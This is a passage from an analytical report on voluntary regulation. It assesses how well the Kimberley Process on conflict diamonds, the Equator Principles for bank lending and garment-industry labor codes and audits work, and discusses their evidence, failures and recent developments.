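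The UN Security Council had imposed sanctions on diamonds from Angola, Sierra Leone and Liberia. The Council of the European Union conceded in *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002) that the sanctions had neither kept those diamonds out of legitimate trade nor ended the wars. Smuggled diamonds look like any others, so banning one country's diamonds achieves little while its neighbors can export freely.

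Peaceful producers such as Botswana feared that a consumer boycott would ruin them too. In 2000 South Africa's government called a meeting of producing states, companies and NGOs in the mining town of Kimberley. That year the industry also founded the World Diamond Council to represent it. Negotiators completed the certification scheme in November 2002, and it took effect in 2003. By 2026 it had 60 participants representing 86 countries, according to *What are ‘blood diamonds’ and why does the Kimberley Process matter?* (The Indian Express, 2026). The EU counts as one participant.

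The negotiators defined conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance conflicts aimed at undermining legitimate governments. A government that joined took on paperwork at its borders and in return got help against its armed opponents, but it accepted no limits on what its own soldiers did in the diamond fields.

### From the mine to the importer

When a digger in Sierra Leone sells a stone to a licensed dealer, who sells it to an exporter, the Kimberley Process leaves the national government to police these first sales. The scheme's own *Find answers to the big challenges we face* explains that participants rely on administrative controls because scientists have not agreed on a way to tell where a stone comes from. If someone smuggles a stone into the country before its first recorded sale, all the later paperwork can be flawless.

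The exporter takes the parcel to a government office. Officials check its contents, have it sealed in a tamper-resistant container, and issue a forgery-resistant certificate stating that the shipment complies with the scheme. In most private regimes an outside firm would give this assurance, but here it comes from a state that may also earn taxes on the export.

Under the EU's regulation, officials admit an arriving parcel only if its seals are unbroken and a valid certificate clearly identifies the shipment. They open every container, or select some based on risk, and compare the contents with the certificate. They must confirm a compliant shipment within ten working days and detain one that breaks the rules. British officials also send confirmation to the exporting country so that its authorities can tell whether the parcel arrived, according to the UK government's *Conflict Diamonds and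 the Kimberley Process*.

Participants report how many carats of rough diamonds they mine, import and export, and at what value. If Sierra Leone reported sending 50,000 carats to the EU and the EU reported receiving 70,000 (invented figures), someone would have to explain the difference. Unexplained differences can lead to removal. In 2004 the participants removed the Republic of Congo, which was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for, and they did not readmit it until 2007. Removal cut the country off from the other participants' markets, because participants may trade rough diamonds only with one another.

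Teams of government, industry and NGO representatives also visit participants to review their controls. The NGOs' delegation, the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, complained in *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025) that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a visit, that others submitted no annual report, and that too many visits were box-ticking.

Government certificates cover only rough stones, and only when they cross a border. The World Diamond Council's System of Warranties, launched in 2002, also covers polished stones and sales within a country. Each seller declares on the invoice that the diamonds come from legitimate sources, and each buyer keeps the invoice and repeats the declaration when reselling the diamonds. The EU's lawmakers expected these warranties to help exporters prove that a parcel had entered Europe legally, so the public scheme relies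 on the private one. The trade publication Rapaport reported that in 2019 the participants endorsed new guidelines for the warranties that refer to conventions on human rights, labor, corruption and money laundering. Sellers' declarations now cover more than the government certificate does. But a jeweler who unknowingly buys a smuggled stone with a plausible invoice will repeat the false declaration when reselling it, as a sawmill can with wood under the FSC label.

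### What the numbers can show

The industry estimated that conflict diamonds made up about 4% of world production in the late 1990s, while some critics said up to 15%. Both figures were rough guesses because smuggled diamonds go unrecorded. SAnews's *Kimberly Process reforms to curb conflict diamond trade* (2013) reports South Africa's mining minister as saying that 99% of traded diamonds were conflict-free. In *Deconstructing the Kimberley Process*, the World Diamond Council credits the scheme with being able to eliminate, within several years, almost all the rough diamonds financing civil war.

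Another popular figure, 99.8%, is the share of world diamond production that the Kimberley Process attributes to its members. It measures how widely states have adopted the scheme, not whether their diamonds are conflict-free.

The fall in conflict diamonds is probably real, but much of it would have happened without the scheme. Sierra Leone's government declared its war over in January 2002, and Angola's war ended that spring, after soldiers killed the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi. Both wars were over before the first Kimberley certificate was issued. Once no rebel army held the diamond fields, rebels' share of the diamond trade would have dropped even without certification.

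Official exports raise a similar problem. Sierra Leone's rose from about $26 million in 2001 to about $142 million in 2005. Supporters attribute the increase to trade moving from smugglers to legal dealers, which surely explains some of it. But exports had already reached about $42 million in 2002, the year before the scheme began, and Sierra Leone had been issuing its own certificates under a UN arrangement since 2000. Peace also let people return to the mines, which increased production. Liberia's legal exports were zero until the Security Council lifted its ban in 2007, so any later increase there is even harder to interpret.

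To separate the scheme's effects from those of the peace, an evaluator would need to compare areas within countries. The evaluator could check whether fighting declined more around riverbed deposits, which rebels can loot by hand, than around deep mines, which need heavy machinery, and whether the gap opened in 2003. Export totals are consistent with a scheme that made smuggling harder and gave postwar governments revenue, but they don't establish that it kept any rebel army from returning.

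### Marange and the departures of two founders

The definition of conflict diamonds did not cover those from Zimbabwe's Marange fields, because no rebels were involved in the violence there. Thousands of people rushed to dig in the fields after diamonds were discovered in 2006. In late 2008 the army moved in to clear them out, and soldiers killed more than 200 people, according to human rights groups. Soldiers then forced others to dig for them.

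The participants nonetheless restricted exports from Marange in 2009 and required Zimbabwe to accept a monitor. The World Diamond Council may be referring to this case when it notes that the scheme has sometimes dealt with violence outside its formal mandate because all the participants accepted its authority. That acceptance did not last. Zimbabwe and its allies pressed to end the restrictions, and in November 2011 the participants let Marange exports resume.

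Global Witness left the following month. IMPACT left in 2017, arguing that the certificates gave consumers false confidence. Under its earlier name, Partnership Africa Canada, it had exposed the trade in Sierra Leone's rebel diamonds. The two groups had done more than any others to start the campaign, and the scheme's supporters could no longer cite their participation as evidence of its credibility. Other NGOs stayed, reasoning that observers inside the scheme can at least see the reports and question governments directly. IMPACT remained critical in November 2025, arguing that the scheme's structure and record made it a poor model for governing minerals (The Northern Miner, *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamonds*, 2025).

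### The embargo on the Central African Republic

The definition plainly covered the case of the Central African Republic. In 2013 the Seleka, a coalition of rebel groups, overthrew the government and used the country's diamonds to fund itself. The participants banned the country's diamond exports that June. The fullest account of what followed is IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic*. IPIS is a Belgian research institute and a member of the Civil Society Coalition, so it is a party to the dispute.

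From 2016 the participants allowed exports from zones that met four conditions: government control, no rebel interference, safe movement, and working systems to monitor and trace diamonds. By 2019 they had approved eight districts in the southwest. Traders complained that the checks on each export caused delays and scared off their financiers. The participants then switched to a lighter system, in which the country notified them of exports and they reviewed them afterward. Most of the mining areas stayed under the ban until November 2024.

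IPIS concludes that the embargo stopped neither smuggling nor the financing of armed groups. Legal buyers left, and criminal networks and mercenaries profited from the black market. Traders paid miners less to offset the risk of handling the stones. Many miners switched to gold, which faced no embargo and became a growing source of money for armed groups. Other countries later passed laws on gold, tin, tantalum and tungsten that placed legal obligations on the companies buying them.

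These findings lack a counterfactual, because IPIS doesn't estimate what the rebels would have earned if exports had stayed legal. The lower prices suggest that the embargo made the stones less valuable, so rebels who taxed or looted the mines may have earned less per stone. But the miners did too, and the move to gold gave armed groups another source of income. The scheme had no budget of its own to help the country meet the conditions. The United States and the EU funded some programs, but these stalled as Russia's Wagner mercenaries became involved in the diamond trade.

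Politics played a large part in the decision to lift the embargo. Russia put the issue on the agenda when it chaired the scheme, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which buys most of the country's legal diamonds, pushed harder as chair in 2024. A review team visited that September. According to IPIS, the delegates then paid little attention to UN and NGO reports of continuing insecurity in the mining areas. In the week of the decision, the Security Council extended its peacekeeping mission because armed groups still threatened the country.

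IPIS expects this to have been the scheme's last embargo. If delegates would not recognize conflict diamonds in a country where rebels were still looting mines, they seem unlikely to recognize them anywhere. Lifting the embargo also makes smuggling harder to detect. A jump in a country's exports normally raises suspicion, but observers expect one after an embargo ends, and dealers could pass off foreign stones as part of the increase.

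### Dubai, November 2025

Changing the definition requires consensus, so a single participant can block it. Attempts to widen the definition failed in 2019 after a three-year review. The IPIS statement *Conflict diamond certification scheme unable and unwilling to reform* (2019) quotes the NGO coordinator Shamiso Mtisi, who called the scheme "a government-dominated body that fails to transcend national interests."

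The industry wanted a wider definition, partly for commercial reasons. Natural diamonds were losing sales, and sellers of laboratory-grown stones advertised theirs as the ethical choice. In May 2025 the African Diamond Producers Association proposed new wording that seemed to have broad support. JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025) reports that the wording would have added diamonds linked to violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private military companies and other non-state actors, and given the scheme an explicit duty to protect mining communities. The definition would still have excluded violence by governments.

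Australia, Canada, the EU, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom blocked the text in Dubai because of that omission. The parties agreed on this much and disagreed about who was to blame:

- The EU's diplomatic service, in the EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025), insisted that diamonds tied to armed conflict or widespread violence by state actors must count as conflict diamonds. It also regretted that the meeting could not discuss Russia, which mines about a third of the world's diamonds and was using the proceeds to fund its war in Ukraine.
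- The World Diamond Council blamed a few participants that "chose politics over people." Its president, Feriel Zerouki, argued that treaties never use the term "state actors", and the council thought those participants were pushing the scheme into matters beyond its authority.
- The Civil Society Coalition reported vetoes "from all sides." It accused many participants of treating violence as a problem only when governments did not commit it.
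- The chair, Ahmed bin Sulayem of the UAE, blamed a "very small minority." In his *Closing Remarks by KP Chair* (2025), bin Sulayem counted 30 participants in favor and only four unwilling at the ministerial meeting, and noted that every African participant there had endorsed the text.

The coalition's account fits the voting rule best. The six opponents did block the proposed text, but African producers rejected the EU's alternative as a threat to their sovereignty, so the alternative would have failed too. Thirty supporters are also only half of the scheme's 60 participants, though some of the others stayed away. Hans Merket, an IPIS researcher, told JCK that everyone knew from the start that the effort would fail, because the EU would never accept a new definition that still let Russian diamonds pass as conflict-free.

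There was a case for accepting the narrower text. Rejecting it did nothing to stop Russian diamonds, which already pass under the old definition, and mining communities lost a promise of protection from militias and mercenaries. The G7 countries had meanwhile restricted Russian diamonds through their own sanctions. But a revised definition that left out governments might have closed the question of including them for years. Under either version, as the coalition pointed out in Dubai, participants would still need consensus to declare that particular diamonds are conflict diamonds, so the accused state or an ally could veto the finding.

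The delegates left without a joint communiqué or a chair for 2026. The United States did not attend.

### New Delhi, 2026

India eventually took the chair. A meeting in Mumbai in May dealt with a funding shortfall at the scheme's secretariat, as the Indian trade body GJEPC reported in *‘What We Saw this Week was the Kimberley Process at its Best’*. The diamond firm Rubel & Ménasché reported in *The Kimberley Process Session Focused on the “3 Cs”* that the meeting made no progress on the definition or on stronger sanctions.

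Technical changes have met less resistance. At the plenary in New Delhi, which opened on 30 November, the UAE presented its first live digital certificate, which customs officers can authenticate by scanning a code. Al Bayan, in *الإمارات تُطلق أول شهادة ذكية للماس الخام* (2026), reports that the compulsory paper certificate still accompanied the shipment and that a cross-border pilot would follow in 2027. Digital certificates should make forgery harder, but they will not stop a deceived or bribed official from issuing a genuine certificate for a smuggled stone.

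The World Diamond Council's new president, Ronnie VanderLinden, asked the delegates to settle the definition that week. According to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*, he said, "We need a decision on two words," presumably meaning "state actors." The plenary was scheduled to run until 4 December. Reports published by 1 December covered the opening session, when participants had not agreed on a new definition.

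## The Equator Principles and bank lending

The Equator Principles depend on banks for enforcement, whereas the Kimberley Process depends on governments' border controls. The banks write environmental and social conditions into loan contracts and can demand repayment if a borrower breaks them. A company that wants to dam a river in a poor country may have little to fear from the local environment ministry, but it can't build without money. This gives lenders power over projects, though there is much less evidence on how they use it.

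### What a bank promises

In project finance, a bank lends to a single large project, such as a mine or a power plant, and expects the project's own income to repay the loan. Banks usually share such loans in a group called a syndicate. *Self-regulation in sustainable finance* (Contreras, Bos and Kleimeier, 2019) explains that the syndicate's lead arrangers investigate the borrower, negotiate the terms and monitor the project, while the other members only supply money.

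Campaigners had long targeted government-backed lenders, and in the 1990s some turned to commercial banks. *The Economic Consequences of Firms' Commitment to ESG Practices* (Amiram, Gavious and colleagues) describes the Equator Principles as partly a response to sustained criticism from the Rainforest Action Network, an American campaign group. Citi drafted the principles, and the first banks adopted them in June 2003. Members have since revised them three times, most recently in 2020. Banks that sign up promise not to provide project finance for new projects costing $10 million or more unless those projects comply.

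Suppose a company wants to build an $800 million dam in Laos, and the reservoir would flood an indigenous community's land and force 2,000 people to move. Under the current Equator Principles (2020), a bank asked to finance the dam first sorts the project by risk. The dam belongs in Category A, which covers projects that could do serious harm that may be irreversible. Category B covers projects with limited and mostly reversible risks, and Category C covers those with minimal risks.

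The company must then assess the dam's environmental and social effects, including risks to human rights and from climate change. Because Laos is not one of the rich countries whose laws the banks presume to be adequate, the assessment has to meet the standards of the World Bank's International Finance Corporation (IFC). Where the dam falls short, the company and the bank agree on an action plan. The company also has to consult the people affected, in their own language and before construction starts, and set up a free procedure for handling their complaints.

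Since the dam would take indigenous land and move the people who live there, the IFC standards call for their free, prior and informed consent. This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because the principles define consent as the aim of a good-faith negotiation and give no individual or subgroup a veto. If it remains unclear whether the community has agreed, the bank takes a consultant's advice and decides whether to accept the shortfall as a "justified deviation".

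An independent consultant reviews all of this before the bank lends. The loan contract requires the company to follow its plans and report at least once a year. An outside expert monitors the dam or verifies the company's monitoring. If the company breaks these terms, the bank gives it time to fix the problem and may then declare a default. The company publishes a summary of its assessment, and the bank reports each year how many projects it financed in each category.

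A bank has the most leverage before it pays out the loan. If it declares a default over a badly run resettlement when a dam is half-built, it may lose money, because the unfinished dam earns no revenue to repay the loan. Lenders therefore have good reason to settle for another action plan instead.

### What is missing

The bank is not bound in a comparable way. The principles set no fines. They also state that they create no rights for anyone and no liability to anyone, so a displaced farmer can't sue a lender for ignoring them.

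No outside body audits the banks either. The scheme's secretariat checks that a bank's annual report contains the required information, but it does not verify the figures or how the bank applies the rules, according to the Equator Principles' *Signatories & EPFI Reporting* page. It would struggle to do so with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, the number given on the scheme's *Our Strategy* page. The scheme now requires each full signatory to undergo an "Independent Review" of a sample of its deals at least every three years and to publish a summary. This is an improvement on self-reporting, but outsiders can learn little about any particular project from a summary.

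The first version also gave affected people no way to complain. The 2006 revision introduced complaint procedures at each project, but the borrower runs them. BankTrack's *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026) describes years of requests for a central procedure for complaints about banks. The association agreed in 2019 to consider one, and its chair later said it would not happen. In 2024 a UN working group on business and human rights criticized the lack of a central procedure, and the scheme's chief executive replied by pointing to the project-level ones. The office puts people who complain to it about a bank in touch with that bank.

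Even the project-level procedures may not exist. BankTrack, which campaigns against harmful bank lending, looked at 37 projects that banks had financed under the principles, in deliberately chosen risky sectors such as mining and hydropower. In 24 of them, it found no evidence of consultation, no evidence of a complaint procedure, or no evidence of either. Some of these projects may have had procedures that BankTrack missed, although local people can't use a complaint procedure if they can't find it either.

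### Who adopted the principles, and why

Early research compared banks rather than projects. *Banking on the Equator* (Scholtens and Dam, 2007) found that adopters were significantly larger than non-adopters and had different social, ethical and environmental policies, but otherwise differed little. It also found no negative share-price reaction around the announcements of adoption. Investors evidently did not expect adoption to cost the banks much, perhaps because the rules were cheap to follow, because their benefits offset their costs, or because investors expected the banks to change little.

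Deshpande's *Equator Principles* quotes Scholtens and Dam, who reject the idea that adoption was mere window dressing because it had some costs and many project finance banks did not adopt. Neither reason is strong, since a bank that only wanted protection from criticism would also accept modest costs, and a bank that campaigners had never heard of would not need that protection. The difference in policies between adopters and non-adopters could also be a selection effect, since banks that already had stricter policies had less to change.

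Contreras and colleagues studied how the Equator Principles spread by mapping 18,729 collaborations between institutions that financed projects from 2003 to 2014. Institutions under the most peer pressure from adopters were 33% more likely to adopt than those under the least. Public campaigns also increased adoption, although they did not seem to affect the largest institutions. This is surprising because Citi drafted the Principles while campaigners were attacking the bank, so the result may apply more to later adopters than to the founders.

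Peer pressure is a plausible explanation, because a lead arranger that must assess a dam would rather work with banks that accept the same assessment. But banks that lend together often share clients and home countries, which could lead them to adopt the principles at similar times without influencing each other. Either way, the study measures only adoption, and Contreras and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no study had shown whether the principles had advanced sustainable development.

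### Whether loans changed

*Does it pay to be Green?*, by Power and Tandja-M. (2025), uses international data on project loans, the kind of lending banks designed the principles for. Companies that borrowed from banks that had adopted the principles paid less interest above a benchmark rate. Power and Tandja-M. suggest that a company signals its environmental commitment by accepting such a lender's scrutiny. The study measures loan terms, so it doesn't show whether the projects did less damage.

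In a working paper published by an institute at Tel Aviv University, Amiram and colleagues examined whether borrowing from an adopting bank is a credible commitment, one that a company would find costly to fake or abandon. Four of the largest American banks adopted the principles at different times: Citi in June 2003, Bank of America in April 2004, Wells Fargo in July 2005 and JPMorgan Chase in December 2006. Amiram and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design on 17,643 corporate loans from 2001 to 2007, comparing each bank's loans before and after it adopted the principles with similar loans from banks that had not yet adopted them or never did.

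After adoption, spreads at the four banks fell by about 0.45 percentage points more than at the comparison banks, or about a fifth of the average spread of 2.13 points. The two groups' spreads had followed similar trends beforehand. Among the 1,340 loans with usable contracts, adopters became about 19 percentage points more likely to include an environmental condition, and these conditions grew by about 164 words.

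These were ordinary corporate loans, which the principles did not cover at the time. In 2013 members extended the rules to some corporate loans, but only those tied to a project. Any effect must therefore have spread from the banks' project finance teams to the rest of their lending. Amiram and colleagues argue that it did, and spreads fell more at lenders with project finance experience, which supports their argument.

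Selection explains part of the result. In comparisons of loans to the same borrower over time, the reduction shrank to about 0.20 points and was significant only at the 10% level. The sample also contains only four adopting banks, however many loans each made. All four were very large and may have changed their pricing during the credit boom for reasons unrelated to the Principles.

Amiram and colleagues also report that after adoption, environmental conditions were associated with more renegotiations and early terminations, which they interpret as enforcement. The conditions may have given banks more bargaining power, but companies renegotiate loans for many reasons, and the data do not show that environmental breaches were the cause.

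The paper's closest measure of harm is a commercial rating of companies' efforts to reduce emissions. Borrowers from adopting banks gained about 8 points on a 100-point scale in the year after the loan. Such ratings rely heavily on what companies disclose, and these loans required more disclosure, so a borrower could have raised its score without cutting emissions. The paper gives fairly good evidence that the four banks' contracts changed, but weak evidence that the environment benefited.

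Adoption may also have affected how much banks lent. *Environmental risk management and financial performance in the banking industry*, a cross-country comparison, associates adoption with more funding activity among banks in developed countries and less among those in developing ones. If stricter local banks turned away risky projects, other lenders may have financed them instead, in which case the total damage would not have fallen.

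A study of harm could compare forest loss or household incomes around dams that adopters financed with those around similar dams they did not finance. Researchers would need to know which dams adopters had financed, but banks publish a project's name only if the client agrees, and BankTrack calls this reporting patchy.

### The Dakota Access Pipeline

In 2016 thousands of protesters camped near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation in North Dakota to stop an oil pipeline from crossing under the Missouri River close to the tribe's water supply. Banks that had adopted the principles, including Citi, were financing the pipeline.

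The lenders could argue that they had followed the rules. The version then in force treated the United States as a country whose laws adequately protect people and the environment. Milbank's *The New Equator Principles* (2020) explains that the banks could therefore assume that compliance with American law satisfied four of the ten principles, those on assessment, management plans, consultation and complaints. The tribe was arguing in court that the government had not followed that law. In 2020, almost three years after the pipeline began carrying oil, a federal judge agreed that officials should have prepared a full environmental impact statement before allowing the crossing.

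BankTrack and its allies launched a campaign in 2017 that helped bring about the 2020 revision. Banks can no longer assume that a rich country's laws satisfy those four principles, and a consultant must evaluate the consultation with indigenous peoples wherever a project triggers the consent standard. The campaigners also wanted banks to stop financing new fossil fuel projects, but they did not get this. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New set of Equator Principles fails to act on indigenous rights* (2019), NGOs said the new text contained "no meaningful improvements".

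That verdict seems too harsh, since the revision closed the gap that had let the lenders defer to American permits. Still, the revision might not have stopped the loan. The pipeline ran just outside the reservation, across land that the tribe claims under old treaties, so the lenders would have had to decide whether the consent standard applied. If it did, they would also have had to decide whether lending despite the tribe's refusal was a justified deviation.

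### The banks that left

The four American banks in the Tel Aviv study all left the Equator Principles in early 2024. Jessop, Binnie and Kerber (2024) reported for Reuters on 5 March that the banks' names had disappeared from the list of signatories. Spokespeople for all four banks said that the principles would continue to inform their work. In Sierra Club's *Big 4 US Banks Abandon Standards to Protect Environment and Communities* (2024), campaigners pointed out that Citi had previously advertised itself as a founding signatory.

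On 1 January 2024, a new legal structure replaced the old Equator Principles association, and members had to become signatories. The Dutch development bank FMO (2024) left the next day, citing this change and the growing reach of European regulation.

Political pressure probably influenced the American banks as well, though the evidence is mostly timing. Republican officials had spent two years accusing financial firms in climate groups of boycotting fossil fuel companies and breaking antitrust law. The same four banks quit one of these groups, the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, between December 2024 and early January 2025, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA* (2025). The Equator Principles website now includes a rule that members must not propose a collective boycott of any client, sector or project.

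The Equator Principles let member banks finance coal plants and pipelines if the borrower followed the required procedure, so the banks that left were giving up a mild commitment. Staying exposed them to some legal and political risk, and they could leave without penalty and still join loan syndicates with the remaining members. By contrast, a country that leaves the Kimberley Process loses access to most of the world's diamond trade.

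Amiram and colleagues' findings on credible commitment apply to borrowers. A mining company that signed a loan with environmental conditions in 2023 still has to meet them, even if its bank has since left the Equator Principles. But the bank can omit those conditions from its next loan, so its promise to require them lasts only as long as it suits the bank. Any pledge that its maker can drop or rewrite has the same weakness, including AI developers' safety commitments.

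The four banks may have kept their standards after leaving. Twenty years of practice may have made the procedures routine, and a bank still wants to know whether protests could shut down a mine it has financed. But this is hard to verify, because a departing bank can make the same statement whether it keeps its standards or abandons them, and it no longer has to file Equator reports. Researchers could repeat the Tel Aviv study in reverse by checking whether environmental conditions became rarer after 2024 in the four banks' published loan contracts than in those of banks that stayed.

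### Membership and revision since 2024

The departures did not lead to a mass exit. BankTrack counted 126 signatories in June 2026, down about 9% from 138. That percentage understates the loss because the four American banks that left are among the world's largest lenders. Commerzbank and Garanti BBVA were among those that joined in 2025, and Sweden's export credit agency joined in September 2026.

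The Nordic bank Nordea left the Equator Principles in April 2026 after more than 18 years, saying it had built environmental and social risks into its own credit processes. It had little project finance left for the rules to cover, and reported only one such deal for 2025.

The scheme announced in 2023 that it would begin reviewing the 2020 text the following year. In 2026, working groups were still choosing topics for a possible update, and BankTrack complained in July that the scheme had published no timetable. Members issued guidance on data centers in June and met in Bangkok in October, but had not released a fifth version by then. The IFC is also revising the standards the principles rely on, so the requirements for a dam in Laos could change even if the banks don't change their own text.

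## Labor codes in global supply chains

Unlike a bank that finances a dam and deals with one borrower for many years, a clothing brand may buy from hundreds of factories that it doesn't own, and it can move an order to a different factory next season. Brands began writing labor codes for these suppliers in the 1990s, after journalists and campaigners reported child labor, unpaid overtime and beatings in factories that made goods for Nike and other well-known companies. Auditors have since carried out many thousands of inspections, which have given researchers plenty of data, most of it discouraging. The best results came in Bangladesh, where brands made legally enforceable promises to trade unions.

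### From a brand's code to the factory floor

Suppose a European brand orders shirts from a factory near Dhaka, and the purchase contract requires the factory to follow the brand's labor code. A typical code bans child and forced labor, caps the working week at 60 hours including overtime, sets fire safety rules, and requires the factory to pay the legal minimum wage and let workers join a union.

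The brand then sends auditors, usually from a hired firm, for a day or more. They walk through the building and check that the exits are clear. They compare time cards with the payroll, interview some workers, and go through the violations with the managers before leaving. The managers write a corrective plan with deadlines, and auditors later check whether the managers followed it. If they didn't, the brand can reduce its orders or stop buying.

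The threat of lost orders does seem to affect compliance. Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* cites a study of Gap's suppliers by Amengual and Distelhorst. They used a regression discontinuity design, comparing factories that barely failed an audit with factories that barely passed, on the assumption that the two groups are otherwise alike. A failing grade improved compliance if it came with a threat of fewer orders.

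Most factories supply several brands, however, so they may face several codes, and a brand that buys a tenth of a factory's output has limited power over it. Companies have responded by forming coalitions that share standards and audits. *A Strategic Management Perspective on Transnational Private Regulation* (Marques, 2016) distinguishes coalitions that include NGOs from those made up only of companies. Company-only coalitions increasingly dominate the clothing industry, and Marques found that they direct their strategies mainly at governments rather than campaigners. This fits the suspicion that companies use codes to ward off regulation, although a coalition that lobbies governments could still run competent audits.

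### Orders that work against the code

The department that writes a brand's labor code rarely places the brand's orders. Buyers do that, and their managers judge them on price and delivery. A buyer's orders can make the code impossible for a supplier to follow.

If a factory has 500 sewing workers and each shirt takes half an hour of work, it can make 48,000 shirts in a 48-hour week and fill an order for 288,000 in six weeks. If the brand then takes two weeks to change the color but keeps the shipping date, the factory has four weeks left and must make 72,000 shirts a week. That takes 36,000 hours of work a week, or 72 hours per worker, which exceeds the code's limit of 60.

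A brand's delay can leave a factory too little time to finish an order within the limit on working hours. The managers can then exceed the limit and falsify the time cards, send part of the order to a workshop that no auditor has visited, or finish late and pay for air freight, which may cost more than they earn on the order. Many would falsify the time cards. An auditor who catches them will record a violation by the factory, although the brand's delay caused it.

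Low prices have a similar effect on wages. *The hidden costs of global supply chain solutions* (LeBaron and Lister, 2021) cites research on multinationals that buy below the cost of production, which leaves suppliers unable to pay even the minimum wage. Codes seldom restrict the brand's own conduct, which LeBaron and Lister consider a basic reason why codes fall short.

Compliance costs money even where buyers behave well. Boudreau cites a study of Costa Rica in which Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues estimated that multinationals' enforcement of labor standards reduced their suppliers' sales and employment but raised their workers' earnings. The country benefited overall, but a supplier that bears the cost alone still has a reason to cheat.

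### What audits at Nike's suppliers achieved

Nike, the campaigners' main target in the 1990s, built one of the largest monitoring programs in the industry. *Does monitoring improve labor standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) analyzed Nike's audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries from 1998 to 2005 and concluded that monitoring alone had produced only limited results. Conditions improved considerably more where Nike also helped suppliers schedule work and raise quality and efficiency.

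This fits the shirt example, since a factory that plans its production well needs less overtime. But Nike probably gave more help to suppliers it trusted and expected to keep, and these may already have been better managed. The study is therefore stronger evidence that audits alone achieved little than that the extra help worked.

LeBaron and Lister list the Nike study among the negative results in their review of 290 articles on private supply chain programs, both social and environmental. They classified 66 results as positive, 78 as negative and 146 as mixed. These counts are less informative than they look. A study counted as positive only if the program succeeded on every measure, so many of the mixed results include real improvements. Some of the positive results concern a company's public image rather than anyone's working conditions, and the review gives weak and strong studies equal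 weight. More usefully, the review found that programs did best on the measures that mattered least to workers and fell short on those that mattered most, such as earnings.

### What auditors report

Audit data can mislead in either direction, because a violation enters the record only if an auditor notices it and writes it down. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, examines what affects whether auditors do so by comparing audits of the same factory. Its data come from one of the world's largest auditing companies and cover 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

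| Feature of the audit | Change in reported violations |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| The factory or its agent paid, rather than the brand | 8% fewer |
| One more training course taken by the best-trained member | 0.14 more violations |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each extra year of experience added less. Graduate degrees made no detectable difference. Surprise visits turned up slightly more violations than announced ones, but the gap could be due to chance.

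Each effect is small, but together they are not trivial. If the effects multiply, an all-male team that includes a returning auditor and is paid by the factory would report about 17% fewer violations than a mixed-gender team of auditors new to the same factory and paid by the brand. When Short and colleagues interviewed managers at auditing firms, none said they considered gender when assigning teams, and few worried about sending the same person back. They chose auditors mostly by language and availability.

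Concern about the client-pays model may be justified even if the 8% figure seems small. Experiments that changed how auditors were paid have found much larger effects in other industries. The 8% figure also measures only the difference between two kinds of audit, so it leaves out violations that both kinds miss, such as those a manager hides with false payroll records.

False records appear to be common. Sarosh Kuruvilla of Cornell University examined more than 40,000 audits from 2011 to 2017 for his book *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains* (2021). In roughly 45% of them, the auditing firm had judged the information it received unreliable. Kuruvilla found little sustained improvement in working conditions over those years. He also saw little sign that brands rewarded compliant suppliers with more orders, so suppliers had little reason to follow the code if they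 could pass the audit without doing so.

His findings make even apparent improvement hard to interpret. Short and colleagues found that a factory's fourth audit reported 2.8 fewer violations than its first. Some managers had presumably fixed the problems, but others may have learned what to hide.

### Wages in Indonesia

The strongest evidence that outside pressure raised wages comes from activist campaigns in the 1990s rather than from auditing programs. The campaigns targeted Indonesian plants that made goods for Nike, Adidas and Reebok. Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, compared wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting plants in the targeted regions or sectors before and after the campaigns began. They used factory survey data, so their results did not depend on what auditors chose to report.

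Indonesia's government was raising the minimum wage at the same time, partly under American pressure, so Harrison and Scorse had to separate the two effects. In an earlier article, *Improving the conditions of workers?* (2006), they estimated that the higher minimum wage raised unskilled workers' real wages by 35% between 1990 and 1996, and that the campaigns added about 20% at exporting and foreign-owned plants that made textiles, footwear and clothing. The law therefore raised wages more than the campaigns did, and it also applied to plants that activists had not targeted.

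Wage increases of this size could have cost workers their jobs. In their working paper *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), Harrison and Scorse found that the higher minimum wage reduced unskilled employment but the campaigns did not. Targeted plants were more likely to close, but surviving plants hired enough people to offset the lost jobs. The 2010 article also reports lower profits and investment, with the added risk of closure falling on smaller plants. The workers who lost their jobs may not have been the ones hired elsewhere, so some could have lost out even if total employment was unchanged.

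The campaigns worked by threatening the reputations of a few famous companies. A factory that makes unbranded T-shirts for a discount chain has much less of a reputation for activists to threaten.

### The ILO's Better Work program

Better Work tries to correct several faults of ordinary auditing. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labor standards, runs the program with the International Finance Corporation. Its staff visit factories unannounced to check whether they comply with national law and international labor standards. They return over the following months to advise a committee of workers and managers, and they also offer training. Brands can buy the reports instead of sending their own auditors.

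A Tufts University team surveyed thousands of workers and managers in Haiti, Indonesia, Jordan, Nicaragua and Vietnam. In 2016 it reported less verbal abuse, less excessive overtime and better pay in factories that had spent longer in the program. Vietnamese factories also became more profitable. Comparing factories by time in the program is imperfect because weak factories may leave or close, which makes the remaining ones look better on average. One part of the evaluation avoided this problem by randomly choosing which supervisors received training. Production lines under trained supervisors became about 22% more productive, so at least this part of the program had benefits that a factory owner would want to pay for.

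The program's forerunner in Cambodia provides evidence on whether publicly naming violators improves compliance. The government required clothing exporters to join, so factories could not select themselves into the program. Until 2006, the ILO named factories that broke the rules, then stopped for several years. Ang and colleagues found that compliance improved more slowly after the naming stopped, though factories did not return to their old practices. Compliance on the published items rose again after the ILO resumed naming factories in 2014.

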